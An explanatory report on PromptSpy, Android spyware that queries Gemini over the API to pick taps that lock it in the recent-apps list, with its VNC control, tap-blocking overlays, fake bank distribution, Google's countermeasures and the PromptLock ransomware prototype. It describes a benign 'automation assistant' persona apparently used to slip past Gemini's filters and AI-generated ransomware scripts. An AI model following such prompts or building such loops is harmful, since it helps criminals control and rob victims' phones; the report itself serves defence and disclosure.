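# PromptSpy: the Android malware that used Google's Gemini while running

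## What is PromptSpy, and how was it found?

PromptSpy is Android spyware that queries Google's Gemini, a generative AI model, while it runs. The Slovak security company ESET described it on 19 February 2026 and named it for the prompts it sends to the model. Most of PromptSpy is conventional, and its main purpose is to give an attacker live remote control of the victim's phone. It uses Gemini only to work out which taps will lock the malicious app in the phone's list of recent apps, so that the user cannot easily swipe it away and the system does not shut it down.

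PromptSpy drew attention for its use of Gemini, although Gemini handles only a supporting task. SecurityWeek's *PromptSpy Android Malware Abuses Gemini AI at Runtime for Persistence* and Infosecurity Magazine's *Android Malware Hijacks Google Gemini to Stay Hidden* both put Gemini in the headline, and ESET described PromptSpy as the first known Android malware to use generative AI in its execution. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* used PromptSpy as a primary example of malware in which a model reads the state of a device and picks the next command. ESET gave the AI less emphasis than the headlines did, saying it makes up a relatively minor part of the code.

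Malware of this kind often comes as two apps. The first, called the dropper, installs the second, called the payload, which does the harm. The payload needs a way to act on the screen, and Android malware often gets one by abusing the Accessibility Service, a feature for users with disabilities that lets an app read the screen and perform taps. Android can't remove these powers because screen readers for blind users need them. Instead, the phone's owner has to switch the service on for each app.

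With that permission PromptSpy can run its VNC component. VNC stands for Virtual Network Computing, a protocol for viewing and controlling a device's screen from a distance, and it has plenty of honest uses in technical support. Here the person at the other end is the attacker, who can watch the phone and tap, swipe and type as if holding it. The traffic passes through a command-and-control server, the attacker's machine that sends orders to the malware and receives what it steals. According to ESET, PromptSpy can send that server:

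- a list of the installed apps;
- the PIN or password of the lock screen, or a video of the user drawing an unlock pattern;
- screenshots on demand;
- recordings of the screen and the user's gestures in whichever apps the server specifies.

The recent-apps lock is one of PromptSpy's methods of persistence, which means staying installed and running. The malware also starts itself when the phone boots. When the user tries to uninstall it or withdraw its accessibility permission, it covers buttons containing words such as "stop" or "Uninstall" with transparent rectangles that intercept taps. ESET found that victims could remove it only by restarting in Safe Mode, which disables third-party apps.

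### How ESET found it

PromptSpy came to light through VirusTotal, which the security company ESET describes as an online service that scans uploaded files with multiple detection engines and lets paying users search the uploads. Anyone can submit a file there, including a worried phone owner, an analyst at a bank, or a malware author checking which scanners recognise their malware. At the time, PromptSpy did not appear in ESET's telemetry, the detection reports sent by devices the company protects.

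On 13 January 2026, VirusTotal received the first three samples, from Hong Kong, of an unknown Android spyware that ESET later named VNCSpy. It already had the VNC component, which allowed full remote control of any phone whose owner switched on the Accessibility Service, but it had no link to Gemini. On 10 February, four samples of a more advanced program based on VNCSpy arrived from Argentina. These were droppers, and ESET found the code that exchanges messages with Gemini in their payload. ESET says it discovered both versions in February, more than two weeks after VNCSpy was uploaded to VirusTotal.

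ESET announced the discovery in a press release on 19 February, nine days after the Argentine uploads. The company credits its researcher Lukáš Štefanko with the discovery and says it had shared the findings with Google (ESET, 2026).

The order of the two versions indicates that the developers had working spyware first and added Gemini later. If they built each file shortly before it was uploaded, adding Gemini took about four weeks at most. However, a file can circulate for a long time before anyone submits it.

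### From the download site to remote control

PromptSpy has never been available on Google Play. VirusTotal's data linked all four droppers to one dedicated download website, which was already offline when ESET examined the files. The site offered an app called MorganArg, probably short for "Morgan Argentina", with an icon modelled on that of Chase, the American bank owned by JPMorgan Chase.

On launch, the dropper opened a web page on a second domain. That domain had also gone offline, but a copy in Google's cache showed the name MorganArg and what was probably an imitation of a Chase website. The dropper then urged the user to install what looked like an updated version of the app. The user had to give the dropper permission to install apps from unknown sources and then install the "update" by hand. The update was PromptSpy, which was already stored inside the dropper.

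When the user opened the new app, it requested access to the Accessibility Service. If the user agreed, the app showed a screen with the words "Loading, please wait". Behind that screen, PromptSpy opened the list of recent apps and began exchanging messages with Gemini about how to lock itself in place. ESET believes PromptSpy locks itself before the VNC session so that nobody closes the app before the operators connect.

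The attack relies on the victim's actions rather than a flaw in Android. The victim has to download an app from a website, allow it to install other apps, install a second app, and then give that second app control of the screen. A cautious person might stop at any of these steps, so the attackers impersonated the same bank throughout. An update prompt from a banking app looks ordinary, as does a loading screen.

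The attack may also have had an earlier stage. ESET searched VirusTotal for the fake bank page's domain and found another malicious app, which it classes as phishing software (software that imitates a trusted service to collect logins). This app displayed the same page in Spanish, with a login button. In the background, it contacted a server for a configuration file containing a link to another app, which it presented to the victim in Spanish as an update. The server no longer responded when ESET tried it, so nobody outside the operation has shown which app the link delivered.

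ESET strongly suspects that the phishing app delivered PromptSpy's dropper. The two apps share a fake bank site, a name and an icon, all of which an imitator could copy. They also share a developer certificate, which is much better evidence. Developers sign every Android app with a private key, so two apps with the same certificate come from someone who holds the same key, unless the key has leaked or was always public. ESET describes this certificate as unique. The evidence that the apps have a common author therefore looks solid, but it is still an inference that the phishing app delivered the dropper. Both apps are called MorganArg, so accounts of the case can confuse them. Infosecurity Magazine uses the name for both the app that distributes PromptSpy and the companion phishing app.

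### Who made it, and for whom

The best clue to PromptSpy's origin is Chinese text that its developers left in the code. ESET found debug strings, which are log messages that help programmers follow what a program is doing, in simplified Chinese. It also found a disabled routine that translates Android's numeric codes for accessibility events into Chinese explanations. Victims would never see this text, and it would help only someone working on the program who reads Chinese.

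From these details, ESET concludes with medium confidence that PromptSpy was developed in a Chinese-speaking environment. That level of confidence seems about right, because a routine of this sort could have come with borrowed code. It could also have been planted as a false clue, though a disabled logging routine would be an obscure place for one. ESET rightly does not base its conclusion on the VNCSpy uploads from Hong Kong, because an upload shows where the submitter was connected and very little about the author. ESET also does not attribute the malware to any named group.

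ESET concludes that the campaign mainly targeted users in Argentina and appears to have had a financial motive. The login page and update message were in Spanish, the app's name points to Argentina, and the droppers were uploaded to VirusTotal from there. The malware's functions are consistent with a financial motive. It can capture the lock-screen PIN, record the screen in apps the operator chooses and let the operator control the phone remotely, which is most of what a thief needs to empty a bank account. However, ESET reports no actual theft, so the motive is an inference from the malware's disguise and design.

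Ground News' *Alert in Argentina for a Fake Investment App* (2026) carries a summary from the Buenos Aires newspaper Clarín, dated the day after ESET's announcement, that describes MorganArg as promising investments and quick returns. ESET mentions only that the app imitates a bank. Both descriptions could be right, since a fake "Morgan" app might offer both banking and investments, but ESET's is safer to rely on because ESET handled the files.

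The people who wrote PromptSpy may also have been different from those who meant to use it in Argentina. Criminals often buy and rent malware from one another. The shared certificate suggests that the same party packaged the phishing app and the dropper, but it cannot show who wrote the spyware inside the dropper.

### Was anyone infected?

When ESET published its findings, it had not seen the dropper or the payload on any device in its telemetry, and it said both might be only proofs of concept, programs built to show that an idea works. ESET had recent reason to be cautious, because it had announced the AI-driven ransomware PromptLock in August 2025 and later reported that the malware matched a prototype by academics at New York University.

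The infrastructure around PromptSpy suggests that it was more than a laboratory exercise. A researcher would not need a download site, a fake bank page in Spanish or a second app with its own update server to show that Gemini can steer a phone. ESET's records list the fake bank's domain from 12 January 2026 and the download site's from 13 January, the day the VNCSpy samples surfaced and four weeks before the droppers did. The download site could have been serving visitors for much of that time, but what it served, if anything, is unknown. Because of these domains, ESET did not rule out that PromptSpy was already in circulation.

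PromptSpy's absence from telemetry is fairly weak evidence that it had no victims, because a security company sees only the devices that run its products, and a small campaign in one country could easily reach none of them. The Argentine uploads are not good evidence of victims either. Four droppers uploaded on one day look more like someone collecting files from the download site, or a developer testing them against the scanners, than a phone owner submitting the one app they had installed. The debugging aids still in the code could point to an unfinished tool or to careless criminals.

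Later evidence has added little. ESET's telemetry registered only one detection of PromptSpy after the announcement. It came three days later, on 22 February 2026, from Ukraine rather than Argentina. A detection means that the security software recognised the file, not that an attacker took over a phone. This one could have come from a real target or from an analyst who had downloaded a sample. In its overview of threats in the first half of 2026, ESET (2026) still calls PromptSpy rare.

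Google's account in May suggests a real operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group refers to a threat actor behind PromptSpy and says that Google disabled the assets associated with the activity. But it gives no number of victims and describes no infected phone, and a developer who had only tested the malware on their own phone might also have had such assets. Most likely, somebody prepared a real fraud campaign against Argentine bank customers, and it either reached very few people or stopped before it reached any.

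## What does PromptSpy ask Gemini to do, and what does the AI add?

PromptSpy asks Gemini how to set the recent-apps lock. That is a simple job on any one phone, but manufacturers have built the lock in different ways:

- On Samsung's Galaxy phones, the user taps the app's icon in the list and selects "Keep open", according to Samsung's *Manage Recent apps on your Galaxy phone or tablet*.
- On realme phones, the user taps three dots in the corner of the app's card and then "Lock", according to realme's *How to lock applications in the background?* (2023).
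- On vivo and iQOO phones, the user swipes down on the app, according to Huawei's *Locking the app in the background on vivo/iQOO phones*.
- On Xiaomi phones, the method varies even within the one make. Don't Kill My App, a website about phones that shut down background apps, gives a downward drag for some models and a long press followed by a padlock icon for others. The long press also appears in Huawei's *Locking the app in the background on Xiaomi phones*, followed by a tap on "Lock".

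These are ordinary help pages. Huawei's are for owners of its wearables, who need the Huawei Health app to keep running on other companies' phones. Spyware developers want to keep their own app running in the same way, without the phone owner's knowledge.

Android malware usually navigates the screen with fixed instructions, according to ESET. The developer specifies either the coordinates of a tap or a selector, a rule for finding an element by a property such as its label. A script that long-presses the app's card and then taps "Lock" might work on one Xiaomi phone but fail on a Samsung, where the option has a different name and requires a different gesture. A script that looks for the English word would also fail on a phone set to Spanish. PromptSpy's developers gave this problem to Gemini instead of writing a separate script for each make and language and repairing the scripts whenever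 a manufacturer redesigned the screen.

### The loop

Once the victim has switched on the Accessibility Service, the process runs as follows:

1. PromptSpy opens the list of recent apps behind its loading screen.
2. Through the Accessibility Service, it collects the details of each element on the hidden screen: the visible text, any description meant for screen readers, the type of element, the app it belongs to and its position. It writes these out as XML, a text format that marks each item with tags.
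3. It sends the XML to Gemini, along with a set of instructions, the goal and the model of the phone.
4. Gemini returns a short reply in JSON, a format made of named fields that a program can easily read. The reply gives a status, a reason, an action and the coordinates for it.
5. PromptSpy carries out the action through the Accessibility Service, reads the screen again and sends Gemini the new description.

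Steps 4 and 5 repeat until Gemini reports that the app is locked. PromptSpy keeps its earlier prompts and Gemini's replies, which gives the model the context it needs for a multi-step task.

Gemini receives the screen's contents as XML text, without an image. The XML gives the exact position of every element, so the model does not have to estimate positions from a picture. But the XML contains only what the Accessibility Service can read. If a phone showed its padlock as an icon with no description, the XML might not indicate that the lock was on.

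Gemini chooses which gesture PromptSpy performs and supplies the coordinates, but it does not write any of the malware's code. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) found that PromptSpy sorts Gemini's replies with a "packed-switch", an instruction in Android programs that jumps to a different piece of existing code for each possible value. The developers had therefore written the gestures in advance.

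### What the prompt contains

The partly redacted prompt that ESET published reads much like the instructions for a legitimate phone-automation tool. It gives the model the role of "Android automation assistant" and explains that the user will provide a description of the current screen and a goal. Google's analysts regard this harmless role as a way around Gemini's safety filters.

Each element in the XML has a "bounds" attribute, which holds the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. The developers told the model to find the place to tap by calculating the centre of that rectangle. They also let it scroll to something off the screen by giving a start point, an end point and a duration for a swipe.

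The most careful part of the prompt is a group of "Core Judgment Rules" about when to stop. The first is "Do NOT guess that the task is completed". The model may report success only when the current XML contains evidence of it, such as a confirmation message or a switch that has changed to "on". If the last action has not yet taken effect, the model should order no action and wait for the next description. If the model is unsure, it should keep the task open and try to verify the result. If the description is empty, it should open the list of recent apps.

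These rules address a known weakness of language models, which can mark a task as done when it isn't. PromptSpy stops prompting Gemini once a response marks the task as complete. If that response is wrong, the app stays unlocked and nothing in the loop catches the mistake. The rules make this less likely, but the same model still selects the actions and evaluates whether they worked.

The prompt also requires the reply to give a status of "IN_PROGRESS", "COMPLETED" or "IMPOSSIBLE". "IMPOSSIBLE" is for cases where the model cannot reach the goal, such as on a phone that has no recent-apps lock. The reply must also include an explanation of what on the screen led to the model's decision. PromptSpy doesn't need the explanation to perform a tap, but it would be useful to a developer reading the logs, and asking a model for its reasons can improve its answers.

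### One step in numbers

ESET published one of Gemini's replies. According to the reply, the list of recent apps is open and includes the malicious app. The next step is a long press on the app's card to bring up a menu, which "should include an option to lock it". The status is "IN_PROGRESS", the action is "LONG_CLICK" and the coordinates are (586, 1126). The swipe fields contain −1 because this action doesn't use them.

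ESET did not publish the XML behind this reply, so the bounds in the following example are invented. Suppose the card's entry in the XML gave them as [40,900][1132,1352]. Android counts pixels from the top-left corner of the screen, so the card would start 40 pixels from the left edge and 900 from the top, and end 1,132 pixels from the left and 1,352 from the top. The centre is the average of each pair:

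x = (40 + 1132) / 2 = 586

y = (900 + 1352) / 2 = 1126

The published reply contains that same point. Calculating it takes only two averages, although GTIG describes this part of the prompt as a request for "complex spatial mathematics". Choosing the right element is harder, and a language model helps with that. Gemini has to recognise which card belongs to the app and work out that a long press will probably open a menu on this phone.

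The next exchange would show whether that guess was right. If a menu appeared, the new XML would contain its entries, and Gemini could tell the malware to tap the centre of "Lock" or its Spanish equivalent. If nothing appeared, Gemini could try another action, such as a downward swipe. A fixed script can recover like this only if its author anticipated the failure.

### An online service, not the assistant on the phone

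Some news coverage misleadingly suggests that PromptSpy takes over the Gemini assistant that comes with many Android phones. Computer Weekly's *PromptSpy Android malware may exploit Gemini AI* refers to "the onboard Google Gemini service", and Infosecurity Magazine says in its headline that the malware hijacks Gemini.

PromptSpy sends requests over the internet to Google's Gemini API, which lets developers' programs use the model. GTIG identifies the requests as HTTP POSTs, the standard way for a program to send data to a web service. To use the API, a program needs an API key, a credential that identifies the account making the request. ESET found that PromptSpy can receive its key from the attackers' command-and-control server.

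So the attackers are either customers of the service or using a customer's key. The malware does not need the Gemini app, so a victim could not interrupt the loop by switching the assistant off. Neither company's analysis suggests a break-in at Google or a flaw in the Gemini app.

### Where ESET and Google differ

ESET and GTIG agree on how the loop works but draw different conclusions about its purpose. In February, ESET reported that the AI model and the prompt are fixed in PromptSpy's code and cannot be changed, and that the malware uses AI only for persistence. In May, GTIG named the module responsible, "GeminiAutomationAgent", and the model it calls, gemini-2.5-flash-lite. It also found that a separate routine adds a "User Goal" to the end of the main prompt, which does not itself include the goal.

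GTIG infers from that separation that the developers probably meant the module to handle several kinds of interaction with the phone. It also judges that they designed the AI component to be extended to a broader range of goals, including interpreting the user's actions in real time and acting on them.

The observation of a separate routine is compatible with ESET's account, because the general instructions can be fixed while another part of the program fills in the task. The text ESET published already has this form, since the general rules come first and a separate line then gives the goal of locking the app.

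The wider purpose is an inference, but the prompt gives it some support that GTIG does not mention. Very little in the general rules concerns the recent-apps lock. The examples of success include messages such as "Saved" and a switch changing state, which would suit many tasks in a phone's settings. If the goal at the end of the prompt were changed, the same rules could presumably guide Gemini through those tasks too.

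PromptSpy's developers may have kept the general instructions apart from the particular task simply because programmers routinely do so, or because they adapted a prompt from an ordinary automation project. GTIG says its examination revealed additional uses for the AI, but the recent-apps lock is the only specific goal that either company names. GTIG also does not list the goal among the parts that operators can replace from their server. The developers could have given Gemini other jobs with little extra work, but it is much less certain that they planned to. Neither company has published an example of PromptSpy using Gemini for another job.

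ESET included GTIG's findings in its own overview of the first half of 2026 without disputing them.

### The spyware that needs no AI

Most of the harm to a victim would come through the VNC component and the person operating it, without involving Gemini. ESET found that PromptSpy encrypts the VNC traffic with AES, a standard cipher, using a key written into the app. The encryption hides the contents from someone watching the network, but an analyst who takes the app apart can recover the key.

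PromptSpy also reports whether the screen is on and which app is in the foreground. With this information, a thief could wait until the owner had put the phone down or opened a banking app.

According to GTIG, PromptSpy can replay the PINs and unlock patterns it captures to get back into a locked phone. GTIG confusingly calls these "biometric data", a term that normally refers to physical characteristics such as fingerprints and faces. Neither company reports that PromptSpy steals fingerprints or face scans, and a victim can change a stolen PIN.

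GTIG does not describe Gemini as having any part in capturing or replaying the codes, although its phrase "these AI-enabled capabilities" suggests otherwise. ESET lists intercepting PINs and patterns among the functions that run over the attackers' own server.

PromptSpy's defence against removal doesn't need AI either. A module that GTIG identifies as "AppProtectionDetector" finds the "Uninstall" button, and PromptSpy places a transparent rectangle over it. The developers left in a debugging option that colours these rectangles, and ESET switched it on to show where they appear.

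PromptSpy finds the buttons by looking for fixed text, such as "Uninstall". The Gemini loop was supposed to improve on this older method. The English words ESET lists would not match "Desinstalar" on a phone set to Spanish, although the full list may contain other languages. The developers used Gemini for the lock and simple text matching for the overlays.

If the phone becomes inactive, PromptSpy's operators can also relaunch the malware through Firebase Cloud Messaging, a Google service that developers use to send messages to their apps. GTIG says they can do this without alerting the victim.

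The operators can also replace parts of their infrastructure while the malware is running. PromptSpy starts with default servers and credentials stored in its code, but its command-and-control channel can deliver new Gemini API keys and a new address for the VNC relay, the server that passes remote-control traffic between the phone and the operator. If a defender blocks a relay or Google revokes a key, the operators can send a replacement without persuading the victim to install anything, as long as the phone can still reach a working command server. GTIG sees this as a sign that the developers expected countermeasures. That seems right, though the design would also suit anyone who changes servers often.

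### What the AI adds, and what it costs

ESET researcher Lukáš Štefanko told Computer Weekly that generative AI lets attackers adapt to "more or less any device, layout, or operation system version", which could greatly increase the number of potential victims. PromptSpy's design supports this in principle, because the same prompt could produce a tap on "Keep open" on a Samsung and a swipe on a vivo. It could also keep working after a redesign that would break a script.

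How well the Gemini-guided locking works in practice is unknown, because ESET published an example exchange and a picture of the app before and after locking, but no success rate across different phones. Working on many phones also matters less for the lock than it would for a more important function, since PromptSpy also keeps itself running by starting automatically when the phone boots and through the Firebase relaunch. An operator who had already connected by VNC could set the lock by hand in a few seconds. ESET believes PromptSpy sets it before that connection, so Gemini mainly helps protect the malware until an operator connects, on phones for which nobody has written a script.

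But the attackers then depend on a service they do not control. The phone must be able to reach Google's servers, although PromptSpy needs an internet connection for remote control anyway. PromptSpy also needs a working API key, which Google can revoke, and the model has to keep returning usable responses. Štefanko points out in ESET's overview that using AI to write malware is basically a one-time task, whereas malware that relies on a model every time it runs can fail when the provider updates the model.

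PromptSpy's fixed choice of model has become a problem for its operators. On 18 September, Google (2026) announced in its Gemini API changelog that it was limiting the Gemini 2.5 models to users who had actively used them before. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite unavailable to new users*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer posted an example of the API rejecting a request for the model that PromptSpy calls. The operators can send PromptSpy a new key, but if ESET is right that the model cannot be changed, a key from a newly opened account would probably no longer work. They would need an account with a history of using the 2.5 models, or a new version of the malware. Google made the change to preserve capacity for existing users, and its notice does not mention malware.

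PromptSpy still needs the victim to grant it the Accessibility Service permission before it can describe the screen to Gemini or carry out the reply. That permission already lets the operators control the phone remotely, as they could with VNCSpy, which had no AI. If Gemini stopped answering, the attackers would lose the automatic lock but keep the rest of the spyware. AI could matter more in malware that gives a model more to do, such as RatHat, in which an AI assistant decides where to tap and scroll (Arntz, 2026, *New Android malware uses AI to steal bank logins and PINs*).

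## What did Google do, and what could it stop?

Google makes both Android and Gemini, the model that PromptSpy queries, so it could block the app on phones and cut off the attackers' access to the Gemini API. Google says it protects phones against known versions of PromptSpy and has disabled assets associated with the activity. It has not said whether disabling those assets cut off the attackers' access to Gemini.

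### From ESET's report to Google's action

ESET shared its findings with Google as a partner in the App Defense Alliance, through which security companies help Google detect malicious Android apps. Google founded the Alliance in 2019 with three mobile security companies, ESET, Lookout and Zimperium. *The App Defense Alliance* (Kleidermacher, 2019) describes the partners' main goal as keeping harmful apps out of the Google Play store. Google connected its detection systems to the partners' scanners so the partners could help check apps before publication.

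The Alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in 2023. Google's *Evolving the App Defense Alliance* (2023) said the company would continue to exchange detection signals directly with ESET and four other security firms. PromptSpy had never been on Google Play, but ESET still reported it to Google. Neither company has said when, but it was probably before ESET's announcement on 19 February, because ESET said that day that Play Protect, Android's built-in malware scanner, protected users against known versions.

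The news site Android Authority asked Google for comment when it published *Android malware is now using Google's own Gemini AI*, and a Google spokesperson replied on 20 February. According to Tech Newsday's *Android malware taps Google's Gemini AI, but Google says users are safe* (2026), the spokesperson said that Google had detected no apps containing the malware on Google Play, and that Play Protect can block malicious apps from outside the store or warn users about them. In Tech Newsday's account, the spokesperson did not mention the attackers' access to Gemini.

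On 11 May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) published its analysis. It repeated the assurances about Google Play and Play Protect, and added that Google had acted against the people behind PromptSpy by "disabling the assets associated with this activity".

GTIG did not say what these assets were. They probably included the accounts behind the Gemini API keys, because the same report says Google responds to abuse of Gemini by disabling malicious accounts. They may also have included an account with Firebase, Google's messaging service for apps.

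GTIG also did not disclose how many keys Google disabled, when it disabled them, how many requests had used them, or whether Google had noticed the activity before ESET reported it. The number of requests would be especially useful because nobody has confirmed a victim. Each request included the phone's model, so any records Google kept could show whether the malware ran on hundreds of phones in Argentina or on a couple of test devices.

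### Blocking the app

Google reviews apps before they appear on Google Play, and says it runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes. It also says it kept more than 1.75 million rule-breaking apps out of the store in 2025. These checks could not stop PromptSpy, because victims got it from the attackers' own website. But attackers who avoid Google Play have to persuade each victim to download an app from an unfamiliar site and approve extra prompts.

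Play Protect also scans apps from outside the store. Google says its real-time scanning identified more than 27 million new malicious ones in 2025, so it can catch some malware that nobody has reported. But for PromptSpy, Google and ESET promise protection only against known versions.

A known version can include more than one file. For example, ESET gives all four droppers and the payload the same detection name. But if the developers changed the code enough, a scanner might miss the new version until somebody found a sample. Neither Google nor ESET has said whether Play Protect would have blocked PromptSpy before ESET reported it.

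Play Protect has a stricter check, called enhanced fraud protection, for apps that users download through a browser or messaging app. It blocks the installation if the app requests a sensitive permission it might abuse for financial fraud. Google says this check blocked 266 million risky installation attempts in 2025.

It is unclear whether this check would stop PromptSpy, although the malware looks like an obvious target. The payload that requested accessibility access came inside the dropper, not directly from a website, and Google does not explain whether the check covers apps installed by other apps. Neither company has published a test of the check against PromptSpy.

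If the scanner missed the malware, the victim still had to approve two requests, one to let the dropper install unknown apps and one to give PromptSpy accessibility access. Refusing the first would have kept the payload off the phone, and refusing the second would have left PromptSpy unable to read the screen or tap on it. These prompts can stop malware that nobody has seen before, which a scanner may miss.

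However, the prompts depend on the victim's judgement. Android can warn that an app wants to control the screen, but someone who thinks the app comes from their bank may see the warning as a normal part of an update. The criminals behind RatHat, AI-assisted Android malware that researchers described in September, also relied on persuasion. According to Arntz, they pressed victims to switch on the Accessibility Service by inventing a "network restriction" or offering money. The app then used that access to tap through the phone's developer settings by itself. Once a victim grants accessibility access, malware may be able to answer later prompts on its own.

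### Checking who made the app

Google is also introducing developer verification, which requires developers to prove their identity and register their apps, including those they distribute outside Google Play. Google (2025) announced this general measure against malware and scams in August 2025, about six months before ESET found PromptSpy.

Google originally planned to start developer verification in September 2026 with every app installed on certified Android devices in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. In June, Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) explained that the first phase would cover only apps from seven participating stores in those countries, including Google's and Samsung's. *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* (Keverenge, 2026) confirmed that this phase began on 30 September. It does not cover Argentina or apps downloaded from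 websites, which is how PromptSpy's victims would have got the malware.

On 19 November, Google said it would begin a global rollout in January 2027, again starting with the seven stores. The requirement will extend to every installation source, including websites, over several months, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Android developer verification will reach every install source*.

People will still be able to install unregistered apps, but the process will be slower. As Simons (2026), in *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*, describes it, the user has to:

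1. turn on an option in the phone's developer settings;
2. unlock the device again and confirm that nobody is pressuring them;
3. restart the phone;
4. wait 24 hours;
5. return to the settings and allow unregistered apps, either for seven days or indefinitely.

The one-day delay could do more than another warning to stop a scam like PromptSpy's. The attackers wanted the victim to install a fake bank update immediately, and a day's wait would give the victim time to call the bank. But the delay also inconveniences people who install unregistered apps for good reasons. Keverenge cites an Android Authority poll in which 82% of respondents called the approach overkill or said it made Android less open.

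Verification establishes who registered an app, not whether the app is safe. Criminals could try to register with a stolen identity or pay someone else to register, but they would have more to lose when Google caught them. The PromptSpy dropper and the related phishing app shared a developer certificate, so if both had been registered to one developer, Google could presumably have blocked them together.

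### Cutting off Gemini

Google can revoke the API key that PromptSpy uses, but the operators can send a replacement while the malware is running, so revoking a single key might interrupt it only briefly.

Disabling the account behind the key would be a bigger obstacle, but criminals can get more accounts. GTIG describes tools that register accounts automatically, get past phone-number checks and combine access to several accounts, but it does not report that PromptSpy's operators used them.

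Google may be able to recognise PromptSpy by its prompt, whichever key it uses. The prompt is fixed in the code, so each copy of the same version should send Gemini the same long instructions. Google could look for those instructions across accounts and disable new keys as they appeared. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google says it protects Gemini with safeguards in the model itself and with classifiers, programs that sort requests by type or risk. It has not said whether it uses classifiers to find PromptSpy.

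The attackers could also still control infected phones remotely if Google cut off their access to Gemini. ESET traced the command-and-control server and the fake bank site to Amazon's hosting service, and the download site to Cloudflare. Google could warn users about those sites or report them, but it could not shut down other companies' servers.

### Why Gemini did not refuse

Each request looked like ordinary phone automation. Phone manufacturers tell customers how to lock an app, and a legitimate automation tool could send a very similar request. The harm came from the app being spyware and the phone's owner not having agreed to the taps, and neither fact was in the request.

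The developers may have given the prompt a harmless persona to get past Gemini's safety filters, as GTIG believes, but the persona probably mattered less than the task. In another case that GTIG describes, attackers told Gemini that it was a security expert and asked it to help find flaws in routers. The persona offered an excuse for that suspicious request, whereas a request to lock an app needs no excuse. Neither GTIG nor ESET reports testing whether Gemini would have refused without the persona.

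Google could make Gemini refuse all requests to operate a phone, but this would also block software testers and people who need automation because they have difficulty using a touchscreen. A narrower refusal would require Gemini to recognise a malicious app from its on-screen text, but criminals design fake banking apps to look ordinary. Google is more likely to catch this kind of abuse by comparing requests with malware samples, such as those ESET found, than by relying on Gemini to judge each request in isolation.

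### Removing PromptSpy

PromptSpy's invisible rectangles obstruct attempts to uninstall it or withdraw its accessibility permission, so victims cannot easily disable its defences before removing it.

Google says Android 16 gives certain apps extra protection against "tapjacking", in which a malicious app uses hidden layers to steal taps. It does not say whether this would stop PromptSpy from covering the uninstall button.

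Restarting the phone in Safe Mode keeps PromptSpy from running, so the rectangles disappear and the buttons work again. ESET gives these steps, although the way into Safe Mode varies between phones:

1. Press and hold the power button.
2. Press and hold "Power off" on the screen, then confirm the restart in Safe Mode.
3. Open Settings, go to Apps, select MorganArg and uninstall it.

The dropper and PromptSpy are separate apps, so it makes sense to check for a second app with the same or a similar name and remove it too. Uninstalling them does not erase anything the attackers have already copied, so a victim should also change the phone's PIN and any passwords entered while PromptSpy was installed, and ask the bank to check for unauthorised payments.

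## Was it the first, and what came before and after?

ESET describes PromptSpy as the first known Android malware to use generative AI "in its execution flow". It also claims, more narrowly, that PromptSpy is the first to use generative AI to operate a phone's screen based on what the screen shows. Both claims look correct, but their wording excludes a good deal of earlier malware.

"Known" restricts the claim to malware that researchers have found and described. "Android" excludes several Windows and Linux programs that queried language models in 2025. "In its execution flow" excludes malware written with AI's help that runs without it, such as COINBAIT, a phishing kit that imitates a cryptocurrency exchange. In February 2026, GTIG reported that COINBAIT's makers had probably used Lovable, an AI service that builds websites from written requests. The finished pages could steal passwords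 without querying a model.

Android.Phantom, the closest forerunner of PromptSpy, uses machine learning but not generative AI. According to Doctor Web's *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps* (2025), a developer added these trojans to updates of at least six games in Xiaomi's app store, which together had more than 155,000 downloads. The main trojan opens websites in a hidden browser, takes screenshots of the ads and uses a TensorFlow model to find where to tap. Its purpose is click fraud, which earns criminals money from fake ad clicks. The report's year is probably a mistake for 2026, because Paganini (2026), in *Machine learning–powered Android Trojans bypass script-based Ad Click detection*, covered the discovery as new on 22 January 2026.

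Malware that examined a screen and decided where to tap existed before PromptSpy, and it probably reached far more phones. Android.Phantom's model picks out elements in a picture, while Gemini can also follow a written goal on a screen it has never seen and explain its choice. But Android.Phantom's model runs on the phone, which helps criminals because there is no API key for a provider to revoke. The malware's second mode streams the hidden browser to a person, who can tap and type in it remotely.

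### PromptLock, the ransomware from a university

PromptSpy was the second piece of AI-powered malware that ESET announced as the first of its kind. ESET (2025) presented PromptLock on 27 August as the first known AI-powered ransomware, which is malware that encrypts or steals a victim's files and demands payment. ESET researchers Anton Cherepanov and Peter Strýček had analysed samples from VirusTotal.

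PromptLock contains fixed prompts, which it sends to gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. The model writes short Lua scripts, and PromptLock runs them to list and inspect the victim's files, copy some to the attacker and encrypt them. The samples also had a function for destroying files, but it was inactive.

ESET said from the start that it considered PromptLock a proof of concept. One clue was a Bitcoin address in the prompt that was reportedly linked to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's creator, so a ransom sent there would probably not have reached the attacker.

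PromptLock came from New York University. Md Raz, a doctoral student there, told CyberScoop in *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that his team had uploaded its prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. ESET found it there without knowing where it came from. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the academic origin two days after announcing the discovery.

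On 3 September, ESET (2025) added a correction to its report, saying that the university's prototype closely resembled the samples. ESET still called the samples the first known case of AI-powered ransomware, which is a fair description of the code, although no criminal had used it.

### What the prototype could do

Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware 3.0*, describe how the prototype attacks a computer in four phases:

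1. It identifies the system and lists the user's files.
2. It picks out files that look sensitive and tries to read them.
3. It chooses whether to steal, encrypt or destroy those files, and does so.
4. It writes a ransom note that refers to what it found.

When a step needs code, the model writes a script and the prototype runs it. The model then reads the log and judges whether the script worked. If it failed, the model's feedback goes into the next attempt.

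The team tested the prototype on a Windows computer, a company server and a Raspberry Pi that stood in for an industrial controller. They prepared 30 sets of 200 to 500 files, ten for each kind of machine, and hid ten sensitive files in each set. They used gpt-oss-20b and the larger gpt-oss-120b.

Both models almost always chose theft for the personal computer, encryption for the server and destruction for the controller. The team counted theft as successful in 65% of runs, encryption in 85% and destruction in 95%. The smaller model identified 63% of the sensitive files and the larger one 69%.

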